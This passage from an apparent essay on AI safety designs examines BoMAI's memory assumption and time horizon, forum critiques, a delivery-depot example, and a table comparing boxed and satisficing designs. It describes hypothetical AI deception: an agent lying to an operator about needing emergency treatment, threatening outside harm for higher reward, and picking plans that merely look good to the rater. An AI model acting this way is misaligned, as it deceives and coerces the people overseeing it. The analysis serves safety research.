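The evidence for the assumption about memory is thin. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) looks at successful neural networks for ten simulated control tasks. The widest layer ranged from 8 units for a pendulum to 1,600 for a robot walking over difficult ground, and tasks with more variables generally needed wider networks. This supports the idea that a larger environment takes more memory to model, but it doesn't test whether modelling a room and its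 surroundings takes more memory than modelling the room alone. Cohen and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

The theorem also gives no date by which BoMAI becomes safe. In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, a forum discussion of an earlier version of the proof, Paul Christiano argued that safety in the long run is easier to prove than it sounds. A false world-model loses credibility whenever its predictions differ from the true model's, so it can mislead the agent only a finite number of times, but one of those times might do irreversible damage. Cohen replied that the design was meant to reject dangerous models without first trying them out. Cohen and colleagues also expect BoMAI to learn very early that opening the door ends the rewards, long before it knows enough about the outside world to make plans there. This argument is informal, but plausible if the mentor demonstrates the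 effect of opening the door in the first few episodes.

The short horizon does not protect the operator. In the forum discussion, Wei Dai imagined an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. BoMAI would say no even if the true answer were yes, because a yes would make the operator leave and end the rewards. BoMAI has a reason to give convincing answers, which will be correct only as far as the operator can tell the difference. It might also threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward. Cohen and colleagues think such a threat would hardly be credible, since BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who could refuse to act.

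At the depot, the operator would have to reward a delivery plan before any van left, so BoMAI would gain nothing from the parcels that a large optimiser later delivered on time. It wouldn't lose anything by proposing the optimiser either, and would include it in the plan if that impressed the operator.

### Computation, goals or horizon

| Design | Computation | Goals | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
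| The 2012 optimiser | Step limit, charge per step and length penalty | No limit | Only present test scores count |
| Armstrong's satisficer | No limit | A verifier forbids significant losses to another goal | No limit |
| BoMAI | Memory penalty on world-models only | No limit | Only the current episode's reward counts |

None of these designs is meant to rely on its computation limits for safety. In the 2012 design, the scorer ignores later results, so a candidate would gain nothing from planning to seize computers later, even without a step limit. If the scorer counted those results, the candidate could gain from the plan however few steps it used. BoMAI's memory penalty is meant to ensure that BoMAI models its horizon as ending at the door.

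The proposal for S limits computation but has neither the short horizon nor the opposed verifier. The depot's designers could add a short horizon by having O predict only how an operator in a sealed room would rate each plan. S would then have no reason to prefer a policy for its effects outside the room, but it would choose the plan that looked most punctual to the operator, even if the parcels would arrive late.
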